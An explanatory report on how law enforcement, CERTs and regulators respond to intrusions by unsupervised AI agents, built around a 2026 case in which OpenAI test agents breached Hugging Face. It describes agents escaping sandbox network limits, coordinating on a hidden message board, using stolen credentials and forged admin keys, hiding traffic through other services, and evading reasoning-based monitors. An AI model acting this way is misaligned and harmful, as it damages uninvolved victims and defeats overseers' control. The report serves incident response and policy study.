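# How law enforcement and CERTs handle harmful acts by unsupervised AI agents

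## What an unsupervised harmful act is and who responds to it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many actions to complete a task without a person approving each one. An agent can break into a computer, copy private data or do other damage even if no one told it to. An unsupervised act is one that no person ordered, approved or watched as it happened. Police forces, prosecutors and computer emergency teams built their procedures around human offenders, and in 2026 they had to apply those procedures to a break-in that software carried out without anyone ordering it.

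On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its internal systems and that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent, but the company did not know which model the agent ran on. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a group of its own models, which had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was giving them.

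An agent has up to three parties behind it: the developer, the company or person that built or trained the model; the deployer, who puts the agent to work and gives it access to tools; and the user, who gives it the task. Suppose a debt-collection firm (the deployer) rents a model from an AI company (the developer) and connects it to the firm's email and payment systems, and a clerk (the user) asks it to recover an overdue invoice. If the agent guesses its way into the debtor's bank account, the AI company knows how it trained the model, the firm knows what access it granted, and the clerk knows what the request was. OpenAI filled all three roles in the July 2026 case, which made it simpler than many others will be.

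Ordinary software also does damage, but it follows instructions that somebody wrote in advance. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says an agent differs because it works out for itself how to reach a goal, and may choose a method that neither its developer nor its deployer anticipated. A deployer can therefore know exactly what task an agent has without knowing what the agent will do to complete it.

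### Three situations

If a thief instructs an agent to break into a payroll system, the law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat the agent as a tool, because the intrusion follows directly from the instructions. The police look for the person who gave them, as they always have. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to get into computers illegally. The order has no provision for an agent that breaks in without being told to.

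This report mainly concerns agents that are given a lawful task but commit a harmful act nobody requested. In these cases, the operator is known and may well cooperate, and records exist, but no person chose the harm. Alston & Bird divides such cases by how foreseeable the act was. At one end, a user gives a broad or vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills, and the agent predictably breaks into a system. At the other, the agent does something that no one involved could reasonably have anticipated. What counts as foreseeable changes with experience, since an operator who has ignored earlier warnings or switched off safety controls will find it harder to claim that the act was unexpected.

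Harmful acts are hardest to handle when nobody can find the agent's operator. Hugging Face was in this position for five days. It could not tell whether the intruder ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Without a known operator, there is nobody to switch the agent off on request, hand over its instructions and reasoning, or stand as defendant in a criminal or civil court.

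Responders seldom know at the start which situation they face. Stolen passwords and strange commands look much the same in a victim's logs whether a criminal, a careless company or nobody in particular set the agent going. Hugging Face went to the police before it could have known what was behind its breach, and the complaint fitted awkwardly once OpenAI's models were identified as the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. In the United States, however, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, even if the victim forgives the act.

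### The prohibited act and the mental state

A crime normally needs both a prohibited act and a blameworthy mental state, which lawyers call *mens rea*. Depending on the offence, this may be intention, knowledge or recklessness. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, explains that because a conviction can cost people their liberty, society mostly reserves it for those who did wrong deliberately and, with some exceptions, spares those who did so by accident. For example, a traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase believing it is her own is not guilty of theft, even though she has done the same thing as a thief.

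A human burglar both commits the act and intends it. When an AI agent does something the law prohibits, the people and companies around it, who are the only ones a court can try, intended something else. Just Security describes the result as a potential accountability gap, with victims and damage but no obvious person to punish.

An agent's written reasoning does not show what anyone at the company knew, even where it looks incriminating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in, which record the agents' instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results. They found agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks. A prosecutor would use such a statement from a human employee as evidence of guilty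 knowledge, whereas from an agent it helps to explain how the break-in happened.

Some criminal lawyers object to classifying everything as either a person or a thing. *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law with a book planned for 2027 or 2028, puts agents in a category between the two. It defines an AI crime as conduct by an agent that would be a crime if a human with the required *mens rea* had done it. On this view an agent resembles a young child, who may act intentionally and still not be fit for punishment. The project proposes punishing only the humans behind the agent, and only if they failed to build a legal-compliance mechanism into it or delegated to it carelessly. At the end of July 2026, Alston & Bird reported no US case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA),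 the main federal hacking law.

### What each institution can and cannot do

Police and prosecutors work to identify offenders and have courts punish them. Unlike others in this field, they can search premises, seize equipment and make arrests. But a prosecution needs a person or a company as its defendant, and usually proof of what that defendant knew or intended. In 2016 MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* quoted Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, as saying that cyberattacks are investigated "so that we can hunt down the bad actor". When nobody requested the harmful act, investigators may trace it to an engineer who was running a routine test.

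A computer emergency response team, or CERT, receives reports of incidents, warns those who may be affected and coordinates the technical repair. Many such teams use the name CSIRT, for computer security incident response team. Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, published such a warning, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), on 21 July, the day OpenAI came forward. A CERT can do most of its work without a culprit. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), which set out how American agencies share this work, defines a cyber incident by the danger to computers, networks or the information on them, without mentioning intent. Under that definition, an agent's break-in is an incident from the start, even if it is never treated as a crime.

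A CERT can ask a developer to share logs or shut down an agent, but it usually cannot compel the developer to comply. *Aspects of Cooperation between CSIRTs and LE* (Ferrara, Portesi and Van Impe, 2022), a training handbook from the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives CSIRTs the task of mitigating incidents, while the police investigate them and the judiciary prosecutes and judges. According to the handbook, CSIRTs deal with the police far more than with prosecutors, and tend to meet judges only when a court calls them as expert witnesses. This limited contact matters for agents because a prosecutor who must decide whether an agent's act was foreseeable needs the CSIRT's technical understanding.

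The American directive divides responsibility similarly. For significant incidents, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads technical help to victims, and a separate office coordinates intelligence.

Unlike CERTs, which can only ask, regulators and attorneys general can compel companies to cooperate, and they do not always need to prove a crime. Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can investigate companies under consumer protection law and sue them in civil court. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). By early August, the attorneys general of 15 states had told the company to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI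 on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California sued in November, four months after the break-in, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). These officials act late, however, and a civil judgment brings damages, penalties or court orders rather than prison.

The developer's own security team is often the only party that holds the transcripts and records of which models were running, and it can stop those models. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July by comparing credentials in its own files with those that Hugging Face had lost. But a developer's team has no authority over other companies' systems, and it works for a company that may become the defendant. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assisted the company's lawyers.

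Independent investigators can correct for this only as far as the developer lets them. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, unpaid, reading transcripts that OpenAI selected and supplied. The company could redact any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of their work. They stated that it had removed nothing important beyond what they flagged, but this gives less assurance about records they never asked for or did not know existed. Nearly all the answers to METR's questions are in the developer's files. Those questions, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, include which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether training had reinforced the behaviour.

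### Where their aims conflict

The oldest conflict is between repairing a compromised machine and preserving the evidence on it. Whoever runs the machine wants to wipe and rebuild it as soon as possible, but an investigator wants it left alone until someone has made an exact copy, since rebuilding can destroy traces of what the intruder did. By the time Hugging Face announced that it had gone to the police, it had already rebuilt the machines the intruder had taken over, although it still had a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI set up a process to preserve files that its agents had left on an outside service before removing them. It also reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected cluster.

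Neither company was doing anything unusual. ENISA's *Training Together to Fight Cybercrime* attributes such interference to different mandates, since CSIRTs are there to limit damage while the police and judiciary are there to preserve evidence and prosecute. The American directive tells federal responders to balance the needs of an investigation against a quick return to normal operations, but leaves the choice to the people on the spot. ENISA's handbook sets the problem as a group discussion for trainees. ENISA's *Incidents Handling and Cybercrime Investigations*, a study of sixteen European countries, found that cooperation between the two communities lowers the risk of compromised evidence. But somebody has to call the police first, and agents complicate that decision. Ferrara and colleagues point out that many incidents are not crimes, so CSIRTs and police do not cooperate on every one.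 A break-in by a human is usually recognizable as a crime at once, but whether a break-in by an agent is criminal depends on what its operators knew. Establishing that may take months, while responders must decide within the first hours whether to copy or wipe the machines.

A developer that quickly publishes everything it knows helps CERTs and other potential victims, but it also gives material to anyone who wants to sue. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, as investigators, they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A subpoena does not require the developer's goodwill, but it covers only the records its issuer knows to request.

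### The order of tasks in a case

The tasks below are in logical order, but in practice they can overlap or happen in a different order. The American directive requires investigation and technical help to run at the same time, and Hugging Face reported its break-in before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. Some tasks still depend on others. A charge or a lawsuit can't go ahead without a culprit, though repair can.

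1. The victim, the developer or an outside party detects the act.
2. Investigators work out which system carried it out and which person or company ran that system. This is attribution.
3. The victim and the operator report the incident, and a CERT warns others at risk and coordinates the repair.
4. Whoever controls the agent stops it. If nobody does, the companies whose machines and accounts it uses have to cut it off.
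5. Investigators secure the records, if necessary with a preservation demand, which formally requires a company to keep specified material until they can obtain it. They then test whether the records are complete and genuine.
6. Prosecutors examine whether any person had the mental state that the offence requires.
7. If someone did, they choose whom to charge: an individual, the company or both.
8. Regulators, attorneys general and victims consider civil action, which can proceed whether or not anyone faces a criminal charge.

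## Detecting the act and finding out whose agent did it

In the Hugging Face case, attribution came a week after the break-in ended, when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their findings on what had looked like separate intrusions.

### The Hugging Face break-in by date

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traced its agents' behaviour back to 8 May 2026, when an agent in a training run could not open the files its task depended on and tried unsuccessfully to access the internet. On 13 May another agent used a stranger's publicly exposed access token, a string of characters that works like a password, to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. On 26 May agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and one of them set up a program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, but its agents were acting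 in other people's names on Hugging Face almost seven weeks before Hugging Face detected an intruder.

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had built inside a shared software store. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders investigating a security alarm found the message board again, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were talking to each other or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals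 "could have triggered an earlier response".

Sources differ on when the break-in began. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI also dates the start of the attack to 11 July, as do Wijk and colleagues. Hugging Face published a chronology, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, but mentions only about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure.

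These dates are consistent if the agents spent the first two days preparing elsewhere, as OpenAI's account suggests. From 9 July the agents were storing material in a stranger's account on another service. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, and on 11 July agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The operation is therefore better dated from 9 July and the break-in from 11 July.

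OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated through the message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents went from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator control over several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

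Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. It later changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the attack's weekend timing had delayed its response. On 16 July it published its notice and said that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

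OpenAI read the notice and, as a customer, asked the victim the next day whether its own data was affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, instead dates this enquiry to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried out the break-in it was asking about.

On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's network. They saw no link to Hugging Face at first. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its investigators had listed them as stolen. The investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.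 OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI alerted it to the break-in, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and the FBI declined to comment. Reuters' sources also said the two companies first discussed the break-in around 20 July, which is compatible with a routine customer enquiry three days earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

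In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fairly describes the alarm about its own network, but without Hugging Face's information OpenAI would have had only some stolen credentials and a strong suspicion. The Record noticed that the two companies' first public accounts differed. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's technical report later reconciled the accounts, explaining that agents had found exposed user credentials and then published a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose their secrets.

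### What a victim can see from its own side

Speed and volume are usually the first signs that an agent is at work. The thousands of events in Hugging Face's log came from a large number of short-lived computing environments, and no person could have typed so many commands over a weekend. An ordinary script could have issued them, but a script follows a fixed sequence, whereas an agent can try something else when a method fails. The security firm Sysdig relied on such behavioural evidence in May 2026, according to the security blog Zero Hunt. An intruder had gone from a first connection to a copied database in under an hour, and Sysdig concluded that neither a human nor a prewritten script had carried out the steps in between. Investigators cannot tell from such evidence whether anyone ordered the break-in.

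Agents' tools also leave traces. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder's software resembled a framework for security research. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes logs full of agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The intruder's choice of targets was another clue. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content it opened was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from hacking tests. A thief would probably have looked for something to sell. In hindsight, an investigator could have listed the organisations that gave AI models those tests and written to each of them. But frameworks and tests circulate widely, and the list would have included universities and security firms as well as AI developers.

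Accounts and network addresses normally belong to somebody, which seems to make them more promising leads, but in this case they mostly belonged to other victims. The agents used the credentials of uninvolved Hugging Face users. They also took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running, and launched part of the attack from it. An investigator who traced the network address would have arrived at that customer. By OpenAI's count, the agents used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, two of them only to read data.

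Some of the traffic stayed within Hugging Face. The agents put their instructions in a public dataset on the company's site, and the compromised servers checked it for new commands every five seconds. In a network log, a Hugging Face server fetching a Hugging Face dataset looks normal. The agents also used public services that store text or take screenshots of web pages, so that the requests came from those services' addresses.

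Hugging Face also could not tell how many agents it was dealing with. Its first notice described one autonomous system, and Reuters wrote of a single agent. The count of about 700 was possible only with the transcripts and the message board, which OpenAI held.

Hugging Face's most direct clue was the name of OpenAI's server. Criminals often attack from machines they have already broken into, so the name could have meant that OpenAI was a victim too. Agents had in fact broken into that server, and only OpenAI's records established that the agents were OpenAI's own.

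A wrong guess about whose agent it was could do serious damage. Schneier predicted that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Between 16 and 21 July, Hugging Face's public account did not rule out a Chinese origin.

### Routes from the act to the operator

The method that worked in July was searching the developer's records. Developers can match a time, a stolen password or a distinctive command from the victim's logs against their agents' transcripts. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" and that he did not know why the leading developers were not doing it. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, which produce too much data for staff to watch in real time.

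Both points have some force. Anthropic, another leading developer, has since shown that large retrospective searches are possible. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. But its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident because nobody had realised that some other test runs also had internet access. A search depends on someone knowing where to look, and on the developer having kept the records and being willing to report what it finds.

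Matching secrets are better evidence than a similar style of attack, because an impostor would need the same secrets. But they are not conclusive. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key, a secret used to create valid credentials, that the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to make themselves administrators of the software store. Tracing that key would have led to two separate groups of agents, and if the key had been on a public website, the second group might have belonged to another company.

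Police usually identify an online offender through account and payment records, by asking a service who registered an account and which card paid for it. An agent can create an account without using any person's details, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the address. After failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email provider that did not require one. A police request about that PyPI account would have led to a disposable mailbox and no payment record.

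Hosting companies can say which customer rented a machine if they still have the records when someone asks. The delay between the act and the request matters more when the machine exists only briefly. In July, Modal could have named its customer, but the customer's program did not require visitors to log in, so there might have been no record of who had used it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs on a code sandbox, an unusually full record of what the agents did, but it still could not name their operator.

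Investigators must know which company to serve before they can use a subpoena or warrant. When an attack passes through several services, each company's answer may only identify the next service, and if a company is abroad, investigators usually also have to send a request to foreign authorities. In the Sysdig case, the intruder spread its requests over 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, whose network many unrelated customers share. If OpenAI had not come forward, the FBI might still have identified it through the server name or the outside storage account, but very unlikely within five days.

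All of these routes get harder if the agent runs on a downloadable model. Its developer has no transcripts to search, because the model runs on somebody else's computers. Identifying the model would not help much either, since thousands of people may have copies. In the Axios article *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute says that stripping the safeguards from such a model is "trivial", and Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs points out that nobody can add controls to copies that people have already downloaded. The best remaining lead is the computing power, if the operator rented it and paid in a traceable way.

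Investigators also have to consider false flags, traces planted to incriminate someone else. OpenAI's public account would help a criminal imitate its agents, for example by leaving test code and rambling monologues on a victim's machines. Agents can also produce misleading traces without anyone planning it, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its logs. A hacker could also order a break-in and then claim the agent acted on its own. The agent's transcript should contain the order, but a hacker who runs the model on their own computer can delete or rewrite the transcript.

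### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information that others could look up. This could help, for example, an investigator who does not know whom to investigate after an incident, or a person who does not know whom to contact to shut a system down. The paper compares this to aircraft identification, where an identifier picks out one particular aircraft as well as its type.

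An identifier would add the link that Hugging Face lacked, because its entry in a register could name the deployer directly. A network address leads to a machine, and a writing style may suggest a model. Identifiers would be most useful for agents doing legitimate work. If the debt-collection agent in the earlier example logged in to a bank under its own identifier and then did something suspicious, the bank would know within minutes whom to call.

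An agent identifier would have been less useful in July. An agent that carries its own identifier may discard it or use another one, and OpenAI's agents had already forged administrator credentials with a stolen key. The operator would have to attach the identifier at a point in the network that the agent could not alter, and these agents had got past network controls. They also sent requests through other companies' services, so Hugging Face would often have received the identifier of the relaying service, if it received any. That service's logs might still have held the agent's identifier, which would have let investigators trace the requests back. Criminals who run downloadable models would leave the identifier off. A website could refuse all unidentified agents, but it would first have to distinguish them from people and ordinary programs.

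The same idea could help inside a company. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the software store, which made it harder to tell their activity there apart. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research runs after the crash in early July. Giving every run a separate credential requires no international register, and it would help staff quickly work out which test had set off an alarm.

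### How the other cases of 2026 came to light

Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, it had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The most serious incident involved four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

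In the PyPI incident, PyPI's automated defences removed the malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner had installed the package to check it for malware. Removing the package did not reveal who had made it, and Anthropic connected it with Claude only when reviewing its own transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, which had also examined the OpenAI case. In that January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

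The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a July test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. In October the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm had resulted.

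| Case | When the agents acted | Who identified them, and when | Delay | Did the victim notice first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help, 20 July | One week | Yes |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 24 July | Up to about three months | No, in the two organisations reached |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | About seven months | Unclear |
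| UK AI Security Institute | July | The institute, by 4 August | Five weeks at most | Unclear |

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. OpenAI reviewed its records and found a few more outside accounts that its agents had used in other tests.

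Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect an intruder because it is an AI company with its own AI-based alarms. Its notice led to much of what followed. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face's help, and Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement. A small business might never notice such a break-in. A later review of transcripts might reveal it if the agent came from a developer's test, but not if the agent belonged to a deployer that kept no transcripts.

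Developers could shorten these delays by monitoring agents while they work, although effectiveness depends on the type of monitor. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the first three incidents. Those that watch agents live and block dangerous actions reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which checks agents' written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack. Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitors classified its actions as causing no real harm.

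## Reporting the incident and coordinating the repair

The main incident-reporting laws of the European Union and the United States did not clearly require Anthropic to notify the three organisations whose systems its agents had entered. Legislators wrote those laws mostly to cover attacks by outsiders on hospitals or power companies, and disasters caused by AI models. The laws may not apply when an agent copies a few files from another organisation's server.

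### What the laws require

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires victims to report significant incidents. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and public administration. The affected organisation must send its national CSIRT or regulator an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others. EU countries had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law, and many missed the deadline.

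The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A victim in Hugging Face's position would have answered yes, and five days later that answer would have looked doubtful. Such a mistake does no harm, since the directive requires only a suspicion. AI developers can also come under NIS2, for example if they sell cloud computing, but they have to report only incidents that affect their own services. That duty does not cover a case where a developer's agent quietly copies another company's files.

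The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) also requires victims to report. Operators in sectors such as power, water and health care will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal civilian cyber agency, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress left the details to CISA, and reporting under the act is voluntary until the agency's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026. Its 2024 draft would have covered more than 300,000 organisations but left out most small businesses.

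The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places the reporting duty on the manufacturer of the flawed hardware or software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that a flaw in its product is being actively exploited, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, has had to send a first warning to a national CSIRT and ENISA within 24 hours and details within 72. It must also inform affected users. When an agent breaks in, the manufacturer may be a third company whose only connection to the case is that it sold the victim software.

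The Act defines active exploitation as a "malicious actor" exploiting a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. That description hardly fits an agent trying to finish a lawful task. But a manufacturer with 24 hours to decide will rarely know that the intruder was an agent or what its task was, so it would be wise to report anyway.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines that range from two days for disruption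 of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The Act places a similar duty on makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027.

The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so a developer could argue that the Act did not apply to them. A regulator could reply that a test with a route to the live internet had become testing in real-world conditions.

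California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest developers reach. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

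The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This last category is closest to what OpenAI's agents did in July, but California would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just escaping its notice.

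| Law | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline | Who receives the report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Victim, in covered sectors | Significant incident affecting its services | 24 hours | National CSIRT or regulator | Yes, through national laws |
| CIRCIA (US) | Victim, in critical infrastructure | Substantial incident | 72 hours | CISA | Only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
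| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Maker of the flawed product | Active exploitation of a flaw, or a severe incident | 24 hours | CSIRT and ENISA, plus affected users | Reporting duties, yes |
| AI Act (EU) | Developer of a highly capable general-purpose model | Serious incident | No fixed period; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Yes |
| SB 53 (California) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |

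### Whether a developer must tell a stranger

None of the five laws requires a developer whose agent has entered someone else's system to tell the system's owner. Suppose an agent in a training exercise gets into the booking system of a dental practice with six employees and copies its internal price list. The practice is too small for NIS2, and it cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The developer knows about the intrusion but does not have to report it either, because nobody has died, no infrastructure has failed and the damage is slight. If the agent had copied patients' names instead, European data protection law would normally require the practice to tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, but the practice may never become aware of it.

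Even when a developer has to report an incident, the victim may not be told. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not have to contact the owner of the computer that the agent broke into, who may be in another country.

Deadlines that run from discovery also favour developers that do not look for incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search some 50 petabytes of records for misconduct by its agents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A competitor that kept no records, or never searched them, would have discovered no incidents and so faced no deadlines. The AI Act goes furthest towards closing this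 gap, because it obliges developers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them.

### How a CERT handles a report

DARPA, the US defence research agency, founded the first CERT at Carnegie Mellon University in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers. The administrators of those computers had no common office to call. Most countries now have a national CERT, and many large companies and government agencies have their own.

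A case begins when someone reports an incident by form, email or telephone. The team acknowledges the report and gives it a number. The team needs to know which system is affected, when the events happened and in which time zone, what evidence exists, and whom to contact. Reports come from victims, other CERTs and security researchers who have found a flaw in someone else's website.

Triage means sorting reports by urgency. An intruder who is still inside a hospital's network comes before a weakness that nobody has used, and a weakness in a widely sold product usually comes before one in a single website. Staff have to do this with little information, often from the first few lines of an email, so a report's wording strongly affects how long it waits.

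Staff then check whether the report is true, a step called validation. They may repeat the described steps on a copy of the system to confirm that the flaw exists, or search the original system's logs for matching activity, which may show whether anyone has used the flaw. A team that only repeats the steps can fix the flaw without learning that someone has already used it to get in.

The team then warns others who may be at risk. It can circulate the intruder's network addresses, file names and methods, with a label showing how widely recipients may share them. If the flaw is in a product, CERTs practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish the details, because publishing at once would help attackers as well as defenders. The CERT at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not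 a fix exists, but can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

Teams need to escalate some cases to the police, to ministers or to CERTs in other countries. Good teams decide in advance what will trigger each escalation, so that nobody has to work it out during an incident. A case can be closed when the flaw is fixed, the victim has good reason to think that the intruder is gone, and the team has recorded what happened. If the intruder was an agent, the victim also needs the developer's assurance that no other agent still has the stolen passwords. In the Hugging Face case, agents running on a second model reused a key that earlier agents had left behind.

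### When the notifier's own agent was the intruder

A security researcher who reports a flaw is usually an outsider with nothing to hide, but a developer reporting its own agent's break-in may send much the same information: the affected page, the flaw, and the steps for reproducing it. A busy triage team can easily mistake the developer's email for an ordinary tip and investigate whether a break-in is possible, without realizing that one has already happened.

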